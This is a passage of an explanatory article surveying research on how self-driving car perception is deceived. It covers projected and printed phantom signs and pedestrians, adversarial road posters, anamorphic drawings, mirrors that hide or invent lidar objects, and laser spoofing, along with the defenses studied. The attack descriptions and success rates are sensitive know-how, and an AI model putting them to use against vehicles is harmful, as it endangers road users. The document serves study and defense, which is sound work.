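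Testing several makes with cameras alone, with cameras and radar, and with lidar would help, but even a dozen makes would differ in their software as well as their sensors. The most direct way to measure what lidar contributes is to run the same car with its lidar on and off, using software trained for each arrangement, which only the manufacturer could easily do. Ordinary drivers who don't expect a wall should also take part, on a simulator or at low speed, because both Musk and Rober make claims about what people would do.

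Tesla already accepts some of this reasoning. In *Article 39*, it acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, light, traffic or the difficulty of the driving. It partly compensates by testing on fixed routes in six European cities and reporting the results separately by weather and time of day. Wall tests also need to account for the conditions they are run in, and they are much cheaper to run.

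The testers should announce the number of runs beforehand and publish all of them, including those in which the car stops in time. For each run they should give the software version, the distance at which braking began and the speed of any impact. A car that hits the wall at 5 mph has done much better than one that hits it at 40, but a count of passes and failures would treat them alike. Someone would also have to repeat the test after each major software release, since the results would apply only to the versions tested.

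## Projected and displayed pictures that a car takes for real objects

A phantom is a projected or displayed picture that a car takes for a real object, and it can make the car brake. It misleads the object detector, a network that finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs in an image and draws a labeled box around each one. A painted wall misleads a different part of the software, making the car misjudge distance, so the car can miss something solid.

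A painted wall misleads the part of the software that judges distance, while a phantom misleads the object detector, a network that finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs in an image and draws a labeled box around each one.

### Why an object detector accepts a picture

Engineers train an object detector's neural network on images in which people have marked the real objects, and adjust it until the boxes it draws around objects match the marks. The network learns which outlines, edges and colors go with the label "pedestrian", and a good photograph of a pedestrian has all of them. Unless the training images also include pictures of people, with those pictures marked as things to ignore, the network has no examples from which to learn to ignore a person on a billboard.

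In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), the best-known study of this problem, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues attribute it to that gap in training. (An ADAS is an advanced driver-assistance system.) On their website, the researchers stress that phantoms are "definitely not bugs", because the detector is working as it was trained to and a programmer cannot fix the problem by adding one rule.

People and detectors also rely on different features. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated pictures based on a stop sign with one feature missing. When the word "STOP" was missing, people recognized a stop sign in 19 percent of the pictures and detectors did in 82 percent. When the octagonal shape was missing, the figures were 35 and 62 percent. The researchers designed the pictures to fool detectors,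 so an ordinary drawing would probably fool detectors less often.

False pedestrians and false signs call for different checks. A real pedestrian is three-dimensional, so a system that measures depth well should detect that a picture of one is flat. But a real stop sign is also flat, so finding a flat surface doesn't distinguish it from a picture. The system has to check whether the sign is the right size, at the right height and on a post, or part of a larger advertisement.

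### The experiments of 2020

In their first demonstration, Nassi and Mirsky's team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X toward it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car identified the picture as a person and braked to 14 mph. A driver following at that speed could probably cope with a 4 mph drop, but the demonstration doesn't show how hard the car would have braked on a highway.

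The team then measured how long a picture had to appear for the car to recognize it. A projector showed stop signs on a white screen 2 m in front of the car for between one video frame (about 41 milliseconds) and a full second. The Tesla recognized every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. If the team played each video once, there were 105 such signs, which makes the result fairly reliable for a screen that close, though a billboard would be much farther away.

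In another demonstration, a Model X with Tesla's Hardware 3 computer drove on Autopilot toward a 42-inch television standing in for a digital billboard. A stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of a McDonald's advertisement, and the car stopped in the road. The team's website says the sign lasted 0.125 seconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarizes a Wired article about the research, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for a device made by Mobileye, so the website may have used the Mobileye figure for the Tesla.

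The team placed the television "in the middle of the road". If that means in the car's path, the car had good reason to stop regardless of what the screen showed. The car's display did show a stop sign, so the picture probably caused the stop, but a run with the unaltered advertisement would have been a useful control.

The Mobileye device was a 630 PRO, a camera that owners add to an ordinary car. It gave false notifications for projected and displayed signs, but it can only warn the driver, not brake. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, also reports that phantoms made a car steer into the oncoming lane.

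### Why radar did not prevent the mistake

The Model X in these experiments had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, as well as cameras, but no lidar. It braked for a picture of a pedestrian on the road, even though such a picture gives neither the radar nor the ultrasonic sensors an echo from a person.

Nassi and colleagues think the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating an object as real even if only the camera detects it. This policy is reasonable for pedestrians. A person reflects radio waves much more weakly than a car does, so a missing radar echo is poor evidence that nobody is there, and hitting a pedestrian is usually far worse than braking unnecessarily. A second sensor can therefore keep the car from taking a picture for a real object only if the software lets that sensor overrule the camera, so designers have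 to decide how to settle disagreements between sensors.

Lidar would give the software better grounds for overruling the camera. A person standing in the road blocks the laser pulses aimed at the road behind them, so if those pulses return from the road surface at the expected distances, the space is empty. These returns are positive evidence of a clear path, whereas a missing radar echo is only a lack of evidence for an obstacle. The 2020 experiments did not test a car with lidar, so they can't show whether one would have used this evidence.

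Lidar would help less with the advertisement. The point cloud would show only a flat panel, and the software would have to detect that the panel was the wrong shape for a stop sign.

### A defense that uses only the camera

Nassi and Mirsky's team also built a defense called GhostBusters, which checks road signs after an object detector has found them. It uses four small networks, each of which receives different information about the sign:

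| Network | What it receives | What may reveal a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign removed | The sign is somewhere a real one would not be, such as in the sky |
| Surface | The sign itself, in color | Bricks or leaves are visible through the sign |
| Light | The brightness of each part of the sign | The sign is brighter than a real one |
| Depth | How the image moves from one frame to the next | The sign and its background move together as one flat surface |

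A fifth network combines their results to determine whether the sign is real. Its inputs are the values that each of the four networks computes just before its yes-or-no output. These values contain more detail than the output alone.

The team set the threshold so that GhostBusters rejected none of the real signs in the test. At that setting, it caught 99.4 percent of the phantoms. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 percent, missing four times as many. The four small networks disagreed in some way on 90 percent of the images, which suggests that they use different evidence. Without the defense, phantoms fooled seven sign detectors between 81 and 99.7 percent of the time. GhostBusters reduced the average below 1 percent, and checking a sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

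The depth network relies on motion, which can also reveal a painted wall. Someone who projects a picture controls its colors but not how the surface behind it moves in the camera's view. The team also altered images with eight known methods for deceiving neural networks, and the combined system resisted these attacks much better than any of the four networks alone.

The test data covered only a narrow range of conditions. The team recorded real signs on city streets at night, and phantom signs projected onto nine surfaces. It used 80 percent of the images for training and the rest for testing, so the test phantoms were probably on the same surfaces as the training phantoms. The data contained no projected pedestrians or vehicles, and no signs on screens or paper.

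The lack of false alarms is also less reassuring than it sounds. A false alarm here means rejecting a real sign, and a car that ignores a real stop sign can cause a worse crash than one that stops for a false sign. If half of the 5,108 test images showed real signs, a system that rejected none of them could still reject about one real sign in 850 in use. A carmaker would want a much lower rate before letting such a system cancel a stop.

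### Printed advertisements

Sunlight washes out a projected picture, so projected phantoms are mainly a problem after dark. Printed pictures work in daylight. They lack two of the clues GhostBusters uses, because ink doesn't glow and a smooth poster has no bricks or leaves visible through it.

In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO with a printed lottery advertisement whose winning numbers were circled, much like European speed-limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30, attached the advertisement to the back of a car, and followed the car around a closed parking lot. The Mobileye device reported a 30 km/h speed limit. It also read an unaltered number in the advertisement as a 50 km/h limit, so an advertiser could produce a false sign unintentionally.

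Before this, the team had projected signs in the wrong colors, and the device accepted all of them. It even accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. It apparently recognized signs by their shape and made little use of color or surroundings. The device was an add-on that only gives warnings, so the experiment doesn't show that a car would have changed its speed.

Nassi, Shams and colleagues suggest that road authorities could put machine-readable codes on genuine signs, or that cars could check signs against a shared database of their locations. Either defense would catch even a false sign that looked perfect, but both depend on the car having its correct location, so false satellite-navigation signals could defeat them. The researchers also suggest using lidar to detect that a picture is flat, but they point out that lidar could not distinguish a solid counterfeit sign from a genuine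 one.

Developers can test for this problem in a simulator before a car reaches the road. *3CSim* (2024) includes simulated advertisements with a pedestrian holding a soft drink, a traffic light, and the slogan "Yield - to Fun", and a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. A car could pass the advertisement tests by ignoring everything on billboards, but it would still have to stop for the person in the T-shirt.

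Newer models that combine vision with language may be better at judging context. In an example from *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o identified a stop sign as part of a billboard and wrote that it "does not directly impact vehicle operation." The study counted this answer as a failure because the task was to flag unusual scenes that might confuse a driving system, and GPT-4o missed the risk that a simpler detector would misread the billboard. One simulated scene is little evidence, but it shows the kind of judgment that the Mobileye device lacked.

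### Pictures on the road surface

A picture lying flat on the road can also look like an obstacle. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, tested camera-only 3D detectors, which estimate each object's position in space as well as in the image. They digitally added a picture 2 m wide and 4 m long to the road in recorded street scenes, 7 to 10 m from the car. They counted the detector as fooled if it reported a vehicle within 2 m of the picture's center.

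They tried an ordinary photograph of a car and posters designed to fool the detectors while looking like road surface to people. The study covered three detectors, each with two different networks for processing the images:

| Detector and image network | Fooled by a photograph of a car | Fooled by a designed poster |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 30% | 63% |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 26% | 60% |
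| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 45% | 49% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 23% | 39% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 6% | 45% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 21% | 37% |

The photograph results are more surprising, because nobody had adapted the photograph to the detectors. BEVDet4D is a version of BEVDet that also uses earlier frames. The earlier frames helped against the designed posters, but with ResNet50 the photograph fooled BEVDet4D more often than it fooled BEVDet. Giving a network more frames evidently does not guarantee that it will use them to check whether an object is flat.

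These percentages probably overstate how often a car would brake. The researchers counted every detection with a confidence score above 0.1 out of 1, and a driving system might well ignore detections with scores that low or wait for several in a row.

They also printed a poster and tested it with their own camera platform. The detector reported a false vehicle in 49 percent of cases in sunlight, 28 percent in shade and 20 percent indoors. They used the platform's lidar only to label training data, and they did not test a commercial car.

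Retraining helped more against some pictures than others. An earlier, more conspicuous poster fooled two of the detectors more than 80 percent of the time. After the researchers added it to the training images, it succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. The posters that resembled road surface still succeeded about 20 percent of the time after similar retraining, because they varied more and looked more like ordinary asphalt.

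### Pictures that depend on the viewpoint

Some street artists draw stretched pictures on the ground that seem to stand upright when seen from the right place. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested whether such a drawing of a car could fool object detectors. They used the driving simulator CARLA and four common detectors, but no real road or commercial car.

The drawings began to fool the detectors at about 10 m, and in good conditions they succeeded every time at 7 to 8 m. Averaged over distances from 3 to 9 m, the success rate was 71 percent in sunshine, 63 percent at night and 56 percent in rain. It also varied by detector, from 71 percent for Faster R-CNN to 27 percent for RetinaNet. The researchers had tuned the drawings on a fifth detector, so their success did not depend on the details of one network.

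Shuvo and Hossain emphasize that a car has little time to respond at such short range. At 40 mph it covers 8 m in less than half a second. The short time also limits the harm, because even a car that braked at 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the drawing would slow by only about 8 mph before reaching it. The danger would be greater if the software kept the false car in memory and continued braking. In a further simulation, the fooled car sent false emergency warnings to other vehicles by radio, and the resulting congestion delayed real safety messages.

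A camera system can use geometry to detect these drawings in two ways. Anything drawn on a flat road appears below the horizon, while the top of any object taller than the camera appears above it. With a camera 1.4 m above the road, a standing adult's head is always above the horizon, which a drawing on the road can't reproduce. The drawing's apparent height also changes as the car approaches. One that looks 1 m tall from 8 m away looks nearly 1.2 m tall from 4 m, whereas a real object's apparent height stays the same. The four detectors process single images, so they do not make this comparison.

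### Small self-driving robots

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes a test on a real but very small vehicle. The robot followed a track at 1 to 2 m per second, using one camera and a neural network for steering. After five seconds of normal driving, a projector added false lane lines to the track for eight seconds.

Over ten trials, the robot's steering differed from normal by an average of 0.274 on its control scale, compared with 0.018 without the projection. The robot's software ran at its usual speed throughout, so a monitor that checked only for computer overload would not have detected the problem. The researchers suggest checking the lines over several frames or against lidar or radar, but they tested neither defense. Lidar might not help much, because real lane lines are also flat.

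The team measured the robot's steering commands, not whether it left its lane. A full-size car has more cameras, often has a map, and may compare the painted lines with curbs and other traffic, so the measured size of the effect does not apply to ordinary roads.

### Current production cars

The closest tests on recent production cars used printed signs. Ma and colleagues drove cars from two leading brands past printed patterns designed to look like decoration. In 97 percent of the runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign. In a separate survey, only 21 percent of people thought the team's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for genuine signs.

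The team did not name the brands. It recorded what the cars displayed, but not whether they slowed down. It tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. Many production cars display a speed limit without acting on it, so a false speed limit on the dashboard is a much smaller problem than a false stop.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found production cars harder to fool when the aim was to hide a real sign rather than fake an object. They tested four popular 2023 and 2024 car models with altered stop and speed-limit signs. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, the car still recognized the sign every time. Both exceptions involved stop signs and the same car.

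One reason may be that three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for just one second, kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its location. This memory helps a car avoid missing real signs, but it also makes the car more vulnerable to phantoms that appear briefly. An alteration that hides a sign has to work every time the car might recognize it, while a false sign has to register only once. If a car has ten independent chances to recognize a sign, an alteration that hides it 80 percent of the time would succeed all ten times in only 11 percent of cases, but a false sign that registers just 20 percent of the time would register at least once in 89 percent of cases. Successive video frames are not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favors false signs.

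No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the projected pedestrian or altered billboard tests with a current production car and measured its braking. The 2020 Tesla results come from Autopilot on Hardware 2.5 and 3, when the cars still had radar, so they do not show how a current Tesla or a Waymo would respond.

Current Teslas may do better with billboards because their driving network learns from video of what drivers did. That video must include many advertisements with people, cars and signs on them, which drivers passed without braking. The older object detectors lacked such examples. But hardly any of the video would show a pedestrian projected onto the road, so the network would have had little chance to learn that it could ignore one.

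## When lidar is deceived

Neither paint nor a projected picture changes the arrival time of a lidar's echo. Projectors emit visible light, while the nine lidars that Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* use near-infrared light. Projectors also don't produce the nanosecond pulses that a lidar times.

Lidar does not always record what is really there. Its distance calculation is valid only if the light went straight to a solid surface and straight back, enough of it returned to trigger the detector, and it came from the lidar's own laser. Mirrors, dark surfaces, fog and other lasers can violate these conditions.

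### Mirrors and glass

A rough surface scatters light in many directions, so some of it returns to the lidar, but a mirror reflects nearly all the light in one direction, usually away from the lidar.

Suppose a mirror 20 m ahead turns the beam toward a parked van 15 m from the mirror. Some light scatters off the van and comes back by the same route. The pulse has traveled 35 m out and 35 m back, which takes about 233 nanoseconds, so the lidar records an object 35 m away in the direction it fired. It puts the van 15 m behind the mirror, where there may be only a brick wall. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, give the general rule:

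measured distance = distance from lidar to mirror + distance from mirror to object

If a mirror reflects the lidar beam toward open sky, no light returns to the sensor, leaving a gap in the point cloud. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) warns that mirror-like surfaces may be invisible to a conventional lidar for this reason.

Motion can reveal a painted road, but it helps less with a mirror, because the reflection of a parked van stays in one place as the car approaches, just as a real van would. The surroundings are a better clue. If the mirror hangs on a wall 20 m away, pulses that just miss the mirror return from the wall, and a lidar should not receive an echo from a van behind a solid wall. A mirror that squarely faces the car from 20 m away produces a false vehicle 40 m ahead, which is a reflection of the car's own front and seems to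 approach at the car's own speed.

A stereo pair would also place the reflected van 35 m away, so stereo and lidar could agree on the same wrong answer.

Glass lets some light through and reflects some, so one pulse can produce several echoes. Engineers call the resulting false points ghosts. For *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) collected 24,412 lidar frames at ten ordinary places with a lot of glass, such as office floors and building entrances. They point out that more sensitive lidars produce more ghosts because such lidars also detect faint echoes that arrive by indirect routes. Lowering the trigger level in Guo's lidar involves the same tradeoff between detecting faint echoes and avoiding ghosts.

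An ordinary lidar reports only points, but Ikeda and colleagues recorded the strength of the returning light about once every nanosecond. They trained a network to distinguish ghosts from glass and solid objects by the shape of this signal. Removing the ghosts cut ghost-induced false detections by a factor of 50 and errors in the lidar's estimate of its own position by up to 66 percent. Commercial units typically do not provide this signal, so the team had to get it from the lidar's internal electronics. A company that designs its own lidar, as Waymo does, could presumably use it.

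### Too little light and too much

A dark, matt surface absorbs most of a laser pulse. Lötscher, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces*, pointed three small sensors at white and black plastic tubes. The lidar detected the white tubes up to 10 m away but the black ones only up to 3 m away. The radar detected the white tubes up to 7 m away and the black ones up to 7.5 m, and a stereo camera with its own infrared light detected both up to 6 m away.

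Within 3 m, the lidar still measured the black tubes accurately. A dark surface therefore mainly delays detection and does not put the object in the wrong place. The lidar was a small model for robots, used on a one-tenth-scale race car, so the distances do not apply to a robotaxi.

The light returning to a lidar from a surface wider than its beam falls with the square of the distance, so a surface that reflects a tenth as much light is detectable only about a third as far away. If a lidar can detect a pale wall at 200 m, it can detect one a tenth as reflective at about 63 m. A car can stop in that distance from 40 mph, but not from 70 mph, which takes about 97 m. The detection range depends on how dark the surface is in infrared light, which its visible color does not reliably show.

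US rules require road signs to have retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back toward its source so that drivers can read the signs at night (*Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity*, 2019). The sheeting also sends back laser light, which often helps lidar. In *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021), a lidar could detect a stop sign and the back of a car with a license plate out to about 114 m. The paper suggests that mirror-like surfaces, by contrast, may reflect the pulses away so that they never return.

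A very strong echo from a reflective sign can also overload the receiver. Light may spill into the measurements for neighboring directions, making the sign appear larger than it is or surrounding it with false points. Waymo says it redesigned its sixth-generation lidar partly to avoid "point cloud distortion near highly reflective signs", but it has not published how often the distortion occurred or how much the new design helps.

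### Fog, spray and exhaust

Fog, road spray and the white exhaust of a cold engine contain droplets that scatter some of the laser light back to the sensor early. A patch of spray 10 m ahead produces an echo after 67 nanoseconds, while the echo from a car 30 m ahead takes 200 nanoseconds. If the lidar accepts the first echo, it records an object where the spray is. The droplets also weaken the light that continues to the car, so the spray can hide the car as well as create a false obstacle.

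*What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes tests with boards of known reflectivity placed 15 m from a lidar. When visibility in the fog was 40 m, the lidar could barely detect the darkest board, which reflected 5 percent of the light. When visibility was 80 m, it detected every target. Traffic signs and other reflective targets remained the most detectable. A dark car in fog is hard to detect because it reflects little light and the fog removes some of that.

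Weather is probably lidar's most familiar problem. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020) reviewed 24 publications on the limits of lidar and found that they mentioned rain, snow and other precipitation most often. Weather affects cameras too, and Waymo (2022) notes that wet roads create reflections in camera images. Fog removes detail from both camera images and lidar point clouds, but it can also add points to a point cloud that look like a surface.

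Waymo says its newest lidar can penetrate heavy spray on freeways, but gives no figures. Software can also check for signs of spray, such as scattered points that change from one frame to the next, whereas the points from a solid car stay together.

### A traffic cone that disappeared

In September 2025, Yahia and colleagues published tests of whether someone could use ordinary mirrors to deceive a self-driving car. They put a 128-line Ouster lidar on the roof of an electric Kia Soul. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and used the CenterPoint neural network to detect objects in the point cloud. They ran the tests in a closed parking lot and on a nearby campus road, in clear, dry weather.

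In the first test, the researchers placed a traffic cone 4 m in front of the stationary car, with a mirror between the lidar and the cone. They made two ten-second recordings at each of four mirror angles. The cone was missing from the point cloud in all eight recordings, and Autoware's map of the surroundings marked its location as free space.

Any board would hide a cone behind it, but the lidar would normally detect the board. Here it missed both the mirror and the cone, and recorded road where they stood. An upright mirror would explain this. The beam would bounce off the mirror and hit the road in front of it, and the lidar would place that point the same distance behind the mirror. Since the road is flat, the false point would land at road level. This is lidar's closest equivalent to a painted wall, because the data show open road where there is something solid.

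A camera near the lidar could not have seen the cone through the mirror either, though Yahia and colleagues describe such an object as invisible only to lidar. The camera would have recorded the mirror's edges and a reflection of the car, which a person would probably recognize. The team did not test whether a driving network would recognize them too.

In the second test, mirrors beside an intersection created a false object as the car turned. The researchers tried mirrors made of two, four or six square tiles and found false points in every trial. With two tiles, CenterPoint reported an unknown object with low confidence. With four it reported a car with 65 percent confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74 percent.

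The researchers then let Autoware drive a car at 8 km/h toward the largest mirror, with a safety driver aboard. The car stopped whenever the false object appeared. In some runs it stopped well before the turn, and in others the object appeared only a few meters away and the car braked abruptly. The paper does not clearly report how many runs produced no false object, so its results do not establish a failure rate.

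At 8 km/h an unnecessary stop is only a nuisance. To study higher speeds, the team used the CARLA simulator, where a car braked from about 25 km/h to a standstill in roughly one second and the vehicle behind hit it. The crash depended on how the researchers had programmed the second vehicle, which reacted late, so the simulation shows that a crash is possible but not how likely it is.

The experiments show that an ordinary mirror can make a lidar miss a real obstacle or report a false one, and that complete driving software may act on the mistake. They do not establish that a Waymo would respond the same way, because CenterPoint used only lidar data, while a Waymo also has radar, cameras and several lidars at different positions. A mirror that deceives a lidar on the roof may reflect the beam from one on the bumper in a different direction.

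The researchers also tried a small thermal camera. It showed the mirror as a cool panel against warmer asphalt, and showed no heat where the lidar had reported a car. They caution that thermal imaging works less well in hot weather, when the mirror and road may be at similar temperatures.

### False laser signals

A lidar's detector cannot by itself distinguish the lidar's own infrared light from another laser's. Researchers have used this to add false objects to a point cloud and to remove real ones.

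Most of the early experiments used one model, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars, three older and six newer. Many of the newer models vary the timing of their pulses unpredictably, and one gives its pulses a recognizable pattern, often called a fingerprint. These features make deliberate deception harder, though manufacturers added them mainly to stop lidars on nearby cars from interfering with each other.

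The researchers could create a false object of a shape they chose, such as a car, only on the VLP-16. Earlier papers had assumed that this would work on lidars in general. Some newer models still recorded thousands of false points at random distances, while others recorded very few. Attackers could also still hide real objects from newer lidars, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*. The newest lidar in the study dates from 2021, so current ones may do better.

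Enough interference can ruin the whole point cloud. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), the result is close to random noise, from which software cannot recover the scene. This is more like a degraded image than an illusion, so the car may be able to detect the failure and slow down.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, robots and drones. They found that distance, viewing angle and the defenses in newer lidars limit what false signals can do. Creating a false object less than 5 m from a car that uses a modern lidar is still difficult. They also emphasize that an error in one sensor matters only if it persists through the rest of the software and changes how the vehicle moves. Many experiments do not test whether this happens.

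### Errors in the car's own position

Many robots and some cars also use lidar to work out where they are. The software compares each point cloud with the previous one and finds the movement that best lines them up. If buildings ahead appear 1 m closer than before, the vehicle has probably moved 1 m forward. False points can cause errors in this calculation because the software may treat their movement as the vehicle's own.

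Two studies from 2026 by largely the same team tested this weakness. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false laser signals. In simulation, the attack caused a position error of at least 3 m in 87 percent of trials on average, compared with 23 percent for an earlier method. It also succeeded in nearly all indoor trials with real equipment, but these again used the old VLP-16 lidar. The researchers expect newer lidars with varied timing or fingerprinted pulses to resist the method.

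They also found a fairly simple defense. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning without using outside light, so false laser signals can't affect them. Software compared the lidar's estimate of the vehicle's movement with the inertial estimate, and switched to the inertial sensors when the two disagreed. In simulation, 96 percent of the software's alarms were correct, and it caught 97 percent of the errors. Inertial estimates drift over time, so they can guide a car through a short disturbance but cannot replace lidar for a whole trip.

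In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a moving mirror instead of a laser to deceive a newer lidar, the Hesai AT128, which checks for its own pulse pattern. The check could not help because the mirror reflected the lidar's own light. Outdoors, three positioning programs made errors of 3.5 to 6 m. According to earlier research that the paper cites, an error of 0.29 m may be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

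The vehicle was an electric wheelchair, and the method lost most of its advantage when the mirror was more than about 3 m from the route. A car usually has more information about its position. Zhang and colleagues note that self-driving cars typically use satellite navigation or a detailed map and combine several sensors. An error of several meters in one lidar program therefore would not necessarily move a robotaxi out of its lane.

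In simulation, putting the moving mirror at random places beside the route raised the average error from 0.1 to 0.2 m to 0.4 to 0.6 m, which suggests that mirrors that just happen to be badly placed could cause smaller errors. Few roadside mirrors swing back and forth, but a glass door or a passing truck with polished sides might have a similar effect.

### How the weaknesses compare

| Cause | Sensors affected | What it takes | Happens by accident? | Would a driver notice? | Usual mistake |
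|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road painted on a wall | Cameras | A very large picture | Almost never | Probably, but not certainly | Missed obstacle |
| Projected or printed object | Cameras | A projector or printer | Yes, with advertisements | Usually | False obstacle or sign |
| Mirror or glass | Lidar and cameras | An ordinary mirror, or nothing | Yes | Usually, though clean glass also fools people | Either |
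| Dark, matt surface | Mainly lidar | Nothing | Yes | Yes by day, less so at night | Late or missed obstacle |
| Highly reflective sign | Mainly lidar | Nothing | Yes | Yes, as an ordinary sign | False points |
| Fog or spray | Lidar and cameras | Nothing | Yes | Yes, but it limits the driver's view too | Either |
| False laser signals | Mainly lidar | Special equipment and skill | Rarely, from other lidars | No, the light is invisible | Either |

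Deceiving a lidar can be cheap. Yahia and colleagues spent about $60 on their mirrors, probably less than a wall-sized print would cost. Sending false laser signals takes far more skill, and newer lidars have made it harder, whereas someone can fool a camera with a printed image without knowing how the camera works.

Lidar compares worst with cameras on illusions that nobody created on purpose. Cities are full of glass, dark cars and wet roads, which can deceive lidar, whereas hardly anyone tries to fool a camera by painting a fake road on a wall across a real one. Because lidar's main weaknesses come up every day, lidar companies can collect thousands of examples to train and test on.

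Lidar can misread a mirror, a dark car or a patch of spray that a driver would usually recognize. Cameras also make many mistakes that a driver usually wouldn't, such as reading a lottery number as a speed limit. With false laser signals, however, a safety driver would see a normal road until the car braked or steered for no apparent reason.

Adding lidar to a camera-only car would help most with pictures. It would help less with mirrors and fog, which affect both sensors. It would also introduce some new errors, caused by dark surfaces, reflective signs and outside lasers. Most of these causes leave the camera image intact, so the car would often have one correct reading and one wrong one, and its software would have to choose between them.

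## Does a second kind of sensor reduce errors or create conflicts?

In August 2025, Elon Musk posted that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor wins when they disagree with the cameras. In the same post, reprinted in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), he wrote that this ambiguity is why Waymos can't drive on highways, and that Tesla turned off its radars to increase safety.

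He argues that sensors sometimes disagree about what is ahead, that the software must then pick one of them, and that the risk of picking wrongly is greater than the benefit of the extra sensor. The first claim is true. The highway example has not held up, since Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with employees aboard. By February 2026, Waymo's driverless mileage included "an expanding network of freeways" (Waymo, 2026).

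Musk had made a narrower version of the argument in 2021, when Tesla was about to drop radar. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" he asked in a tweet quoted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision* (2021). The next month, he conceded in private messages to Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. His objection to adding a crude sensor therefore doesn't extend to one as detailed as lidar.

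Removing lidar also leaves the camera's mistakes in place. If the camera system mistakes a painted wall for open road, lidar gives the car conflicting evidence, though the car might still choose wrongly. Without lidar, the car has no warning. The drawback of lidar is that it makes its own mistakes, such as detecting a nonexistent object behind a pane of glass, which a camera-only car would never brake for. Whether lidar is worth adding depends on how many camera errors it prevents and how many new errors it creates.

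### Combining evidence before deciding

Waymo rejects Musk's second claim, that the software must choose one sensor over another. "It's not like they're voting," Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at the company, said in a Google DeepMind podcast transcribed in StationLM's *Waymo* (2025). He compared the sensors to a person's eyes. The left eye sees the nose on the right and the right eye sees it on the left, but the brain combines the two views without choosing between them. Waymo's software likewise keeps an estimate of the scene and updates it with evidence from every sensor. Vanhoucke said one can prove that information from additional sources, even if noisy, only improves the estimate.

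The simplest version of this calculation gives each measurement a weight equal to one divided by the square of its typical error:

combined distance = (distance 1 / error 1² + distance 2 / error 2²) / (1 / error 1² + 1 / error 2²)

Suppose a camera system puts a parked van at 54 m, with a typical error of 4 m, and a second sensor puts it at 50 m, with a typical error of 2 m. Combining the two readings, with four times as much weight on the more accurate one, gives a distance of 50.8 m. The typical error falls to about 1.8 m, which is smaller than either sensor's error alone.

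The improvement depends on the software having accurate estimates of each sensor's error. Visual illusions make this difficult because the image is clear and the camera's estimate may look reliable. If the cameras place the road surface 150 m ahead, lidar places a wall at 50 m, and the software treats both as accurate to within 1 m, the formula gives 100 m, where neither sensor detected anything. The software therefore also has to allow for one sensor being completely wrong. Electrek, which sides with Waymo, concedes Musk's point that badly combined sensors add noise.

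### What a second sensor does to the error rates

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1 percent of obstacles and each detect a false obstacle in 1 percent of clear scenes. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 1 percent of 1 percent of the time, or once in 10,000. The car could brake when either system detects an obstacle, or only when both do:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms | Missed obstacles if both systems miss together in 0.5% of cases |
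|---|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| Brake only if both detect it | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.5% |

Musk's objection has some merit against the either-sensor rule. Most scenes contain no obstacle, so there are far more chances for a false alarm than for a missed obstacle. If one scene in 1,000 contains an obstacle, then in 100,000 scenes this rule prevents about one missed obstacle and adds about 990 false alarms. Real systems have much lower error rates than in this example, but the imbalance remains.

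A designer can offset the extra false alarms by making both systems require stronger evidence before they report an obstacle. Suppose this halves each system's false alarms to 0.5 percent but doubles its misses to 2 percent. If the car brakes when either system detects an obstacle, the false alarm rate is about 1 percent, the same as for one sensor in the original example, but the car misses only 0.04 percent of obstacles instead of 1 percent. A second sensor can therefore reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, provided the two sensors' mistakes are independent.

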